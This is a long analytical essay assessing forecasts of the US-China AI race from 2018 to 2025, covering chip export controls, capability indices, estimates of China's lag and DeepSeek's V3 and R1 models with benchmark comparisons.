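Schmidt stood to gain from more spending on AI. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, noted that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and had a huge holding in Google's parent company. Vanian also wrote that Schmidt and some politicians appeared to be stoking fears about China to make AI funding seem urgent. Besides Catz, the commissioners included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Their companies sold cloud computing, and the Commission recommended that the government pay for cloud computing for researchers. According to Verdict, Chaillan was listed as the founder of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies.

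The people who rejected the warnings also had interests at stake. Iyer and Groen were defending organisations they helped to run, and any official who agreed with Chaillan would have been admitting failure.

People with a stake in AI can still be right, though their interests can explain why they speak up or which facts they mention. Schmidt had much the same interests when he correctly forecast in 2020 that America would lead for another five years and when he suggested that China would pass it soon afterwards, which has not happened so far. People who know a field well enough to judge it usually have money or a career in it, so ignoring everyone with a stake would leave few informed witnesses. It makes more sense to check the evidence they give, and to be most wary where they give none, as with Chaillan's classified information.

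A shared assumption explains the main mistakes in these warnings more simply than self-interest does. Allison and Schmidt treated data and the number of people using a product as signs of where AI was heading, and so did many analysts with no financial stake.

### Why the conditional warnings are hard to score

Chaillan's "already over" was an unconditional claim that later events could contradict. The Commission warned only that the United States might lose its lead by 2031 if current trends continued, and they did not. Private investment in American AI companies grew more than fivefold between 2021 and 2025, mostly because investors saw from ChatGPT how much such systems might earn. If the United States still leads in 2031, that will not show that the Commission was wrong. It also will not show that the Commission saved the American lead, since its advice had little to do with the growth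 in investment, which was the largest change.

Someone whose warning does not come true can always say that people heeded it. One way to check this is to see which steps the government took and whether they came early enough to affect the result.

Congress took some of the Commission's advice. According to The Washington Times, it had put 19 of the recommendations into an earlier defence bill. In 2022 it approved $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, slightly more than the Commission had suggested. But it did not double research funding every year, which was one of the most expensive measures the commissioners had called for. The United States still kept its lead in frontier models through 2025, which suggests that the commissioners overestimated how much the lead depended on federal research money.

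### Whether the chip controls changed the outcome

The export controls of 7 October 2022 are the step most likely to have changed the outcome. Wilse-Samson's *Chapter 4* describes how they limited sales to China, restricted Americans from helping Chinese chipmakers, and covered foreign products made with American technology. Chinese developers could no longer legally buy Nvidia's A100 and H100, the main chips for training large models.

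The controls came too late to explain why America was ahead when ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks later. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the controls were introduced. They probably made it harder for China to catch up afterwards, because Chinese developers could otherwise have bought more of the best chips. But American companies had far more money to spend on chips, so they would probably have had more computing power even without the controls.

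The effect on China's own chip industry is harder to judge. When the Commission published its report in March 2021, Work said the United States was two generations ahead in advanced hardware, according to WestExec. He warned that this lead could become a two-generation deficit if China absorbed Taiwan, which is 110 miles from the mainland and makes the majority of the most advanced chips. Three years later the gap had barely moved. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, about five years behind the Taiwanese company TSMC, and quoted an industry analyst who said Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier.

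By that measure, the United States and its partners met the Commission's target. But the gap was the same size before the October 2022 controls, so its persistence alone does not show that the controls worked, though China might have narrowed it without them. China had also been unable to buy the most advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML since 2019, an important restriction that came before the Commission's report.

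The equipment controls also had large gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that in 2024 ASML sold most of its immersion machines, which are one step below its most advanced, to China. Reinsch (2024) argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that controls also encourage China to develop its own equipment and buy more from other countries. If that is right, the controls may have slowed China in the years after 2022 but made it less dependent on American technology later, and they could be judged differently in 2031 than they are today.

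## The early sceptics, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute estimated that China had about half the AI capability of the United States. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, he listed the belief that China was winning an AI arms race as one of four myths. He ranked China's commercial AI sector second in the world, but thought that people who said China was ahead had looked at too few of the things AI depends on.

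### How Ding's index worked

Ding compared the countries on four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. For each driver, he used one to three proxy indicators and calculated each country's share of the world total. In the commercial sector, for example, China had 23 percent of the world's AI companies, 6.6 percent of the investment in them from 2012 to 2016, and, according to CB Insights, 48 percent of start-up funding in 2017. Those shares average 25.9 percent. Ding then averaged the four drivers with equal weight to get what he called the AI Potential Index, on which a country that controlled all AI technology would score 100.

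| Driver | Shares of the world total that Ding averaged | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market; funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reconfigurable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment 2012–2016; start-up funding 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
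| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

Most of the American lead came from hardware. The four American scores total about 62 points more than the Chinese ones, and hardware accounts for 40 of those points.

China led only in data, but some people thought data would decide the contest. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, called it the "primary means of production". Ding used the index to test that view. China was 14.5 points ahead in data and 76.1 points behind on the other three drivers combined, so data would have to count about 5.2 times as much as each of the others for the two countries to be level. (Ding's looser figure was "over four times".) Lu's argument therefore needed an extreme weighting, though this did not prove him wrong.

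Ding called the index a first cut, and some of its indicators were poor. The number of phone users does not measure how useful their data is, and the conference figures stopped in 2015. Without the start-up funding figure, which a few very large deals had inflated, China would have scored 14 and the United States would have stayed at 33. China had just passed the United States in number of supercomputers, but Ding sensibly left them out because their link to AI was speculative.

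### The Center for Data Innovation's scores

The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, published in August 2019, reached the same ranking with 30 indicators. It gave the United States 44.2 out of 100 points, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. In January 2021 Castro and McLaughlin (2021) updated about half of the indicators in a new edition. They divided the points for each indicator among the United States, China and the EU in proportion to each one's figure. China had 214 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States 113 and the EU 91, so if that indicator was worth two points, China got 1.02.

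| Category, 2021 edition | Points available | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Companies, funding and patents | 25 | 15.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Data | 25 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| **Total** | **100** | **44.6** | **32.0** | **23.3** |

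The scores for talent and adoption are from 2019, and the categories don't add up exactly because of rounding.

Castro and McLaughlin made data worth 25 points and hardware only 10, even though they noted that the computing power used for the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. If the two weights were swapped and each competitor kept the same share of the points in every category, the United States would score about 49 and China about 28. So even analysts who thought China was behind probably underestimated how much chips would matter.

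China gained on the United States, or extended a lead over it, in more than half of the updated indicators. The overall US lead still grew from 11.9 points to 12.6, because the United States did so well on heavily weighted indicators such as start-up funding.

### Foreign chips and American software

Several sceptics asked who made the parts that Chinese AI companies used. Ding noted that four of the top ten American chipmakers, but none of the top ten Chinese ones, specialised in graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were designed for images but turned out to be very good at training AI. XD Huang, a Microsoft researcher, called GPUs "the real weapon" and said that one of the company's speech recognition projects would have taken four years longer without them. China's chip factories met less than 13 percent of the country's demand for integrated circuits.

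Ding did report signs of progress. The Chinese start-up Cambricon had designed a chip six times faster than standard GPUs at some AI tasks, and China's science ministry wanted a chip 20 times better than Nvidia's M40 by 2021. But the M40 dated from 2015 and Nvidia kept releasing better chips, so even meeting that target might not have closed the gap. In 2020, eight of the 15 largest semiconductor firms by sales were American and none were Chinese, according to Castro and McLaughlin.

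Gregory Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he described "significant and under-reported dependencies" on the United States among leading Chinese companies. The drone maker DJI, for instance, developed all of its flight software in Palo Alto, California, and American components made up nearly 35 percent of the cost of its parts. A year and a half later, Allison and Schmidt still counted DJI's market share as evidence of Chinese strength, which it was, though it also partly reflected American strength.

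Other analysts pointed to *frameworks*, libraries of ready-made code that developers use to build and train AI systems. The two dominant frameworks were Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. In 2019 Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner argued in DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* that China lacked a solid, independent base in AI's foundational technologies. Toner found it "hard to imagine" people seeing China as a world leader while American frameworks were so dominant, according to CSET's *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* (2019). Hu and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that some people in the Chinese industry were also worried and wanted a strong Chinese framework in case of a "doomsday scenario".

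The worry about chips held up much better than the worry about frameworks. TensorFlow and PyTorch are open-source, so Chinese developers who have downloaded them can keep using and changing them whatever the US government decides. Chips wear out and become outdated, and a company that wants more computing power has to buy more of them. Chinese companies also built their own frameworks. The *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)*, from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, describes many uses of Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. But Chinese developers could train strong language models without waiting for these to replace the American frameworks.

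### Chinese documents and announced budgets

Ding based much of his report on Chinese texts that he translated himself, which let him correct small errors that made China look stronger. For example, some English-language accounts described the State Council's industry targets as "market size". The Chinese term means gross output, which is larger than final sales because it also includes what industries sell to one another.

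Chinese documents were also often franker about China's weaknesses than American commentary was. Allen quoted a January 2018 Chinese white paper that admitted "the overall level of development still lags behind that of developed countries". A Tsinghua University study said China was strong in applications but weak in hardware and algorithms.

Ding suggested that China's supposed advantage from lax privacy rules might be ending, because the government had just issued a data protection standard that was stricter than the EU's in some ways. But the Center for Data Innovation pointed out that nobody was legally enforcing the standard, and that Chinese companies still seemed to face fewer restrictions than American ones.

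Officials also often announced far more money than they spent. Allen himself wrote that Chinese government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", citing two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion). He gave no time period, so the claim could have been true of spending over many years, but the commitments were weak evidence of actual spending.

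Acharya and Arnold based their much lower estimate for 2018 on the finance ministry's totals for research spending. They used descriptions of individual grants and projects to estimate AI's share, which came to about 1 to 3 percent of basic research and 3 to 10 percent of applied research and development. With a very rough allowance for military research, the total was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion.

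Acharya and Arnold also showed how little of the money announced for guidance funds might reach AI companies in a year. They found 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology and together aimed to raise $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds had raised at most a third of what they announced, which would leave $209 billion. Even if the 48 funds invested as fast as China's big semiconductor fund, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018, most of it on technologies other than AI. Acharya and Arnold's generous estimate for AI was $2 billion to $8 billion, or about 1 percent of the announced sum.

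One widely repeated figure has been traced to a July 2018 speech by VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general. Jamieson estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that this was government money or that it was for research, and she did not publish her method. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

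### Invention and diffusion

Ding later argued that both governments were too concerned with who invents AI. In a Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he said that a country's economic power depends more on *diffusion*, how widely a technology spreads through its economy. This applies to *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which many industries can use.

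Ding's main example was machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany were more scientifically advanced than the United States and built very sophisticated tools. But American manufacturers adopted machine tools across many more industries and used them to make standardised, interchangeable parts, which raised productivity and helped make the United States the leading economic power. Ding attributed the difference to how each country trained engineers and connected them with industry. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained many, but they concentrated on theory and had few links with industry. The United States founded universities in every state to teach practical subjects.

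Kai-Fu Lee had also said that applying AI mattered more than inventing it, but he thought China would be better at applying it. He and Ding disagreed partly about what counts as applying a technology, and a country could do very well by Lee's standard and badly by Ding's. Lee mostly had in mind fast-moving start-ups and apps with hundreds of millions of users. Ding was asking how an advance at a technology giant would reach a production line in a minor Chinese city, which requires ordinary companies to have engineers who can adapt it.

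In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding based his case against a Chinese lead in AI on the limited spread of earlier digital technologies among Chinese businesses, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. He had also warned in the interview that the Chinese government tended to impose technical standards before it knew which technology would work best.

Health records illustrate the problem he described. Almost every Chinese health care provider had an electronic system by 2019, according to Castro and McLaughlin, but the systems usually could not exchange data, so patients carried printed records from one hospital to another. Counting only how many hospitals had gone digital would have missed this. Georg Stieler, a consultant working in China, said in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) that he saw few uses of AI there beyond face and voice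 recognition.

Surveys suggested the opposite. In 2018, 32 percent of Chinese firms said they were adopting AI and 53 percent said they were piloting it, compared with 22 and 29 percent of American firms, according to the Center for Data Innovation. But in the interview Ding cited a US Census Bureau survey from the same year in which only 3 percent of American firms had adopted AI. The two surveys must have covered different kinds of firms or defined AI differently, and the Chinese figure may be just as sensitive to such choices. The Chinese results were also strangely uniform, with the share of firms using or piloting AI differing by at most 6 percentage points between industries, compared with up to 32 points in the United States. The Center for Data Innovation thought this might show how widely the Chinese valued AI. It could also mean that managers in every industry knew the government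 wanted them to use AI and answered accordingly.

Later evidence is more favourable to China, at least for language models. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says local adoption of these models is high, though hardware problems still hinder wider use. *China's AI Takes Off* (2026), from the East Asian Institute, says China's AI industry allows rapid deployment across the economy. *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, from Sinification, presents a Chinese argument that the country should build on its advantage in scaling up applications, and that state companies and government departments should create the demand.

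Demand for automation may also favour the United States. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that high American wages give companies a stronger reason to automate. That is plausible, but the piece also claims that industrial revolutions happen only in democratic capitalist countries, which is doubtful because imperial Germany was a leader in the second.

None of this shows whether China has the weakness Ding described. Many people can use a chatbot without their employers reorganising any work around it. Ding estimates that the economic effects may take four decades to appear, which would mean the 2050s. His evidence also comes from only a few industrial revolutions, and AI may spread faster than machine tools did because a company can start using it without building anything.

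### What the sceptics got right

The sceptics were right that the United States led, and it kept that lead through 2023. They had an easier task than the people they criticised, because they mostly described the present and gave no dates. Their numbers are harder to check than their rankings, because no test could show whether China had exactly half of America's AI capability in 2018, or 32 points to America's 44.6 in 2021.

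The sceptics' reasons were mostly good as well. None of them predicted how important language models would become, but Ding stressed GPUs and basic research, and both mattered a great deal. He also cited Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, who attributed America's strength to its advanced research laboratories. LeCun named OpenAI among the leaders, which Eric Schmidt had not done a few months earlier.

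Ding wrote that catching up on chips "may take a long time, if it happens at all". Seven years later, Chinese AI chips still did not match Nvidia's, according to MERICS (2025). American export controls explain some of the gap after 2022, but it existed before then.

Some of the sceptics' arguments implied that the overall gap would last. In 2019, Ding told a US government commission that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI technology and that the American advantages were structural (CSET, *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*). His claim about overtaking has held up, but his testimony would have been a poor guide to how closely China could follow, since a country with structural disadvantages can still be only months behind.

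The sceptics did see why China might stay close behind the United States. Ding wrote in 2018 that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere. A year later, the Center for Data Innovation explained that this was because AI researchers often published their models' designs and training methods. It added that Chinese researchers seemed to translate English papers far more often than Western researchers translated Chinese ones, so China learned more from the United States than the other way round.

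None of the early sceptics predicted that China would catch up quickly once someone else had shown what to build. Castro and McLaughlin came closest, predicting that China would "eventually" close the gap unless American policy changed, but they gave no date and based the prediction on China's steady progress across their indicators. Ding already knew that Chinese developers could copy published methods quickly but depended on foreign chips to use those methods at the largest scale. Those two facts would have supported a better forecast, that China would follow the United States closely but find it hard to pass. That forecast describes China's position in language models through 2025 better than any of the dated predictions of overtaking.

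## After ChatGPT: the view that China was years behind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, no Chinese company had anything like it. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Two days later the search company Baidu launched Ernie Bot, supposedly China's answer to ChatGPT, but showed only prerecorded demonstrations. Analysts who had long said that China was behind could now point to a product anyone could try, and their view became the common one outside China. That view was fairly accurate in 2023 but badly out of date by the end of 2024.

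### What people could see in 2023

Other Chinese companies followed Baidu within weeks. The software company 360 demonstrated a model on 29 March and Alibaba invited testers on 7 April, according to DataFunTalk's *Overview of Chinese Companies' ChatGPT-like Products and Large Language Model Initiatives*. But the newsletter Turing Post noted that most Chinese developers seemed to be aiming to match OpenAI's older models. Early users also found that Ernie Bot made mistakes in basic maths and translation.

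Chinese models were also slow to reach the public. Rules on AI-generated content took effect in January 2023, a stricter draft followed in April, and the first eight approved models reached the public only in August. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blames the delay on regulation. The American chip controls of October 2022 gave people another reason to expect China to stay behind.

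In August 2023 China Daily (2023) reported that China had developed more than 80 large language models, "all potential rivals to ChatGPT". That count is particularly weak evidence against the view that China was years behind, because a country can have 80 models without having one as good as GPT-4.

A few people still thought China and the United States were level. In January 2023, the journalist Craig S. Smith wrote that the two had reached parity in developing AI, according to *Will China Surpass the US in AI?*, a collection of such claims by Improve the News. GPT-4's release two months later showed that he was wrong about language models.

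### Ding and Xiao's count of Chinese models

In April 2023, Ding and Xiao published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a study of 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, some of which produced images or video as well as text. They read the technical papers, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs and followed online discussion in Chinese. They concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones.

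One of their two kinds of evidence for this was model size. Huawei's PanGu-α, announced in April 2021, had 207 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. But Huawei's team stopped training early, and PanGu-α got only about a fifth of the training compute that GPT-3 did. Ding and Xiao knew that parameters were a rough guide, and gave the example of WuDao 2.0, a 2021 release from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. English-language reports had celebrated it for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it was a series of separate models, and no paper clearly described the whole.

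The other evidence was benchmark scores. In 2021, an English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Such tests mostly ask short questions with definite answers, so a model could score very well on them and still be a poor chatbot.

In an interview that June, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding put the lag at one and a half to two years, counting from the release of GPT-3 to the first Chinese models that performed as well on various benchmarks. The compute figures fit this estimate. The first model in the study that clearly exceeded GPT-3's training compute was Yuan 1.0, by the server maker Inspur. It appeared in October 2021, 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

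The study's main limitation was that it ended in 2022. Yuan 1.0 used the most training compute of any model for which Ding and Xiao gave a figure, at about 4 × 10²³ operations. GPT-4 used roughly fifty times as much. Chinese labs could therefore be close behind the models publicly known in 2022 and still far behind the one OpenAI was about to release.

### "Years, not months"

Two months after their study, Xiao and Ding published a much less flattering estimate with Helen Toner of CSET. Their Foreign Affairs article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), said that China trailed its competitors in language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the lag was at least two or three years.

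The essay was a reply to people who used China as an argument against regulating AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman had warned the US Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else would progress faster. Toner and colleagues answered that Chinese developers already faced stricter rules, had worse access to chips and depended on foreign research. They compared China's labs to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. The comparison explains the dependence well, but it fits poorly with the view that China was years behind, because a cyclist has to be very close to the leaders to benefit from their slipstream.

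Toner and colleagues based their estimate on what researchers believed, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of models. The researchers knew the Chinese models well and were speaking after Ernie Bot's poor start. But Toner and colleagues did not name the models they had in mind. They also did not say whether they meant the age of the American models that China had matched or the time China would need to match GPT-4.

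Ding repeated the essay's "years, not months" in his written testimony to a Senate committee on 19 September 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He took his chip figures from the April study and said that the American lead "should endure". The testimony was mostly about how technologies spread through an economy, and its evidence on how far China lagged in language models was the same as in June. In August he had called China "very far behind", which is too vague to check.

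So Ding had a part in most of the dated estimates, much as Eric Schmidt had in the warnings of 2020 and 2021. Some independent support came from Joseph Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, who also thought China was probably two years behind, and from Nestor Maslej of Stanford's AI Index, who called the United States "really far ahead" in generative AI.

### How the estimates compare with later measurements

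Epoch AI later calculated the gap from benchmark results. For each day since early 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score on its capability scale and found when the leading American model had last been at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The pairs below come from the same data, and the gap for each is the time from the American model's release until the first Chinese model matched it.

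| American model | First Chinese model to match it | Months between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2022 | Yi-34B, November 2023 | 11 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 4 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.5 |
| o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version, May 2025 | 6 |
| o3, April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | More than 8 |

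The early rows are uncertain. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and DeepSeek-V2 at 125.5, but the plausible range for each is about ten points wide, and some Chinese models from early 2024 have no score at all. The 3.5-month lag may also be an underestimate, because Epoch AI gives a single score to the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3. If only the later version was as good as o1-preview, the first Chinese model to match o1-preview was DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and the lag was about four months.

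Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, so they could not have shown a two-year gap in June 2023 even if there was one. Their maximum of 14 months therefore does not rule out the "two or three years" estimate for that time. The dates when Chinese labs matched earlier American models give a rougher check. Chinese labs had matched GPT-3, from May 2020, by the middle of 2022 according to Ding, but did not match GPT-3.5 until November 2023 according to Epoch AI. The best Chinese models in June 2023 were therefore probably somewhere between the two, which puts the backward-looking gap between seven months and three years. A gap of two years is quite possible, but three or more looks too high.

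The estimate was much less accurate as a forecast. GPT-4 was the best model in the world when the essay came out, and a lag of two or three years meant China would match it between March 2025 and March 2026. DeepSeek matched it in May 2024, 11 months after the essay. Ding's own figure of one and a half to two years, based on comparing actual models, was closer but still too long. It implied that China would match GPT-4 between September 2024 and March 2025.

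Toner and colleagues did not forecast that the lag would stay the same, and they allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". Ding's forecast that the American lead would endure was correct through 2025, but for much of that time the lead was only a few months, shorter than most people would have expected after hearing "years".

### Why the lag shrank

Ding's 2023 explanation of the lag was also a reason to expect it to shrink. He said that OpenAI and DeepMind were free to explore, while the best Chinese corporate labs had to meet commercial targets. Chinese labs therefore put money and people into something like GPT-3 only once others had shown that it worked. If that is right, they spent part of the lag of one and a half to two years deciding whether to build a large language model. After ChatGPT, nobody in the Chinese industry needed persuading, so the next lag should have been shorter.

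Ding had a reason to doubt this. He thought the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT owed a lot to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. He had seen no Chinese paper that used the method on a large language model, and he suspected that it took practical know-how that nobody could learn by reading about it. His worry was sensible, but Chinese developers acquired whatever know-how they lacked, or found a way around it, within about a year.

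### Signs in Yi, Qwen and DeepSeek-V2

Anyone could have noticed the change, because the models were open-weight and free to test. In November 2023 the start-up 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee had founded that year, released Yi-34B. It scores 117 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 114 for Llama 2-70B, Meta's best open-weight model at the time. Yi-34B was also trained with about a quarter less compute than Llama 2-70B.

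Alibaba's Qwen models improved steadily. Of the September 2023 models that have scores, the best got 112, below GPT-3.5. Qwen2-72B reached 125 in June 2024. Qwen2.5-72B reached 129 that September, slightly above Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, which took about five times as much compute to train.

DeepSeek-V2 was probably the clearest sign. DeepSeek trained it with about 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. Some of that saving came from 14 months of progress in methods that everyone could use. But Meta used nearly eight times as much compute to train Llama 3-70B, which it released only three weeks before DeepSeek-V2. Llama 3-70B scores about six points lower, though its score is very uncertain.

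Some people outside China did notice. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an August 2024 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Dahlgren (2024) listed Qwen with Meta's Llama and France's Mistral as examples of open models and asked whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if the United States restricted its own. In July 2024, Huey-Meei Chang of CSET had called the race to lead in AI "a draw with the momentum in China's favor". That overstated China's position on the best models, but it was closer to what happened over the next six months than the view that China was years behind.

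In December 2024 Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, predicted that China would start to lead the AI race in 2025 because it was leading in open source. He was wrong about the overall lead but right about open models. By the end of 2025, several Chinese open models scored higher than the best from any American company.

Most others probably discounted these models because they had learned to distrust announcements from China. Ding complained in 2023 that people overhyped every new Chinese model, and WuDao 2.0 and Ernie Bot were both examples. The good models were also hard to identify among so many. MERICS counted 117 approved models at one point, and NBR's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* described a rapidly growing field in which investors struggled to see how anyone would make money. By the time a Chinese model caught up with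 an American one, OpenAI or a rival had usually released something better, so China looked as far behind as ever to anyone who didn't measure the gap in months.

### The dispute among AI safety writers

People worried about the dangers of advanced AI also cared how far behind China was, because if China was not a serious competitor, American companies could slow down without being overtaken. In 2023 and 2024, some of these people argued that China had neither the means nor the desire to compete in building artificial general intelligence, and one said that no country outside the West posed any appreciable risk.

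In 2025 a critic posted a collection of these statements online as failed predictions and complained that hardly anyone had admitted the mistake. Several of the people quoted, and others, replied that the critic had misread the statements. One had only pointed out that a long report by a congressional commission gave no evidence that China was racing towards general intelligence. Another had been speaking on a podcast two years earlier and describing the situation at that time. Others said they had always expected China to follow quickly, and that it still had too little computing power to get there first.

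These replies are mostly fair. A strong model from a company owned by a hedge fund is weak evidence about whether the Chinese government is racing to build general intelligence, because that depends on the government's intentions. The claim that China lacked the means to compete held up much worse, at least if staying within a few months of the leader counts as competing. But the critic also went too far in saying that China had caught up and was even ahead, since no Chinese model had matched o3 on Epoch AI's scale.

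### How the estimate went out of date

The claim that China is two years behind applies only to the date when someone makes it, because repeating it later compares China with newer American models. In June 2023, it meant that the best Chinese models were about as good as American ones from mid-2021, which may have been true. In December 2024, it meant they were about as good as the original ChatGPT. But Yi-34B had reached that level a year earlier, and DeepSeek-V3 was by then about 20 points above that level, more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

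Quotations also lose their dates as people repeat them. Improve the News lists Tsai's remark, which begins "I think, today", under 4 March 2025. It gives the same date for the National Security Commission's 2021 warning, so this is probably when someone added the quotations to the site. A reader who took that date at face value would think Alibaba's chairman still saw a two-year lag ten weeks after DeepSeek-V3 came out.

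Naming the models would have prevented this. The statement "Chinese labs matched GPT-3 after one and a half to two years" was true in 2023 and still true in 2025, and it might lead readers to ask how long the labs took to match GPT-4.

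## DeepSeek and the claim that the gap had closed

The view that China was years behind lost much of its support in one week of January 2025. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. On 27 January investors sold American technology shares heavily, and some commentators concluded that China had caught up or moved ahead. DeepSeek had built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it had released on 26 December 2024 to much less attention.

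### What was new in DeepSeek-V3

V3 is a *mixture of experts*. Most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than a model of the same size that uses all of them, as many language models do.

The idea was years old, but DeepSeek made it work more efficiently. Such models tend to pick the same few experts, leaving the rest poorly trained and some chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's selection score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. The adjustment affects which experts the model picks but not how much their output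 counts.

DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster and takes less memory. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), nobody had previously shown that this worked for such a large model.

### How R1 learned to reason

R1 is a *reasoning model*, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had made such models famous with o1-preview in September 2024 but had not published its training method. DeepSeek published both its method and R1's weights.

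Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method. They started with the base version of V3 and gave it problems in maths, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt earned a reward, and the training method compared that reward with those of the other attempts:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

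Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like that in the right attempts. DeepSeek's method uses only the group's own results, whereas the more common method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how good each attempt is.

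This training alone raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. The model also began to write longer answers and check its own work, although nobody had given it examples of how to reason. But its working mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in several stages that included readable examples. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Gibney (2025) reports that Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said R1 had "kick-started a revolution" among researchers.

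### R1's scores beside o1's

Guo and colleagues gave scores for both R1 and o1 on ten benchmarks, and each model came out ahead on five. These are eight of them:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | 65.9% | 63.4% |
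| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 effectively tied on AIME 2024 and SWE-bench, the two results people quoted most. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's lead was less than a fifth of a problem, and its lead on SWE-bench was one or two tasks out of 500. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, beat both models on SWE-bench with 50.8 percent. R1's largest lead on any of the ten benchmarks was 2.5 percentage points, while o1 led by 17 points on SimpleQA. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions.

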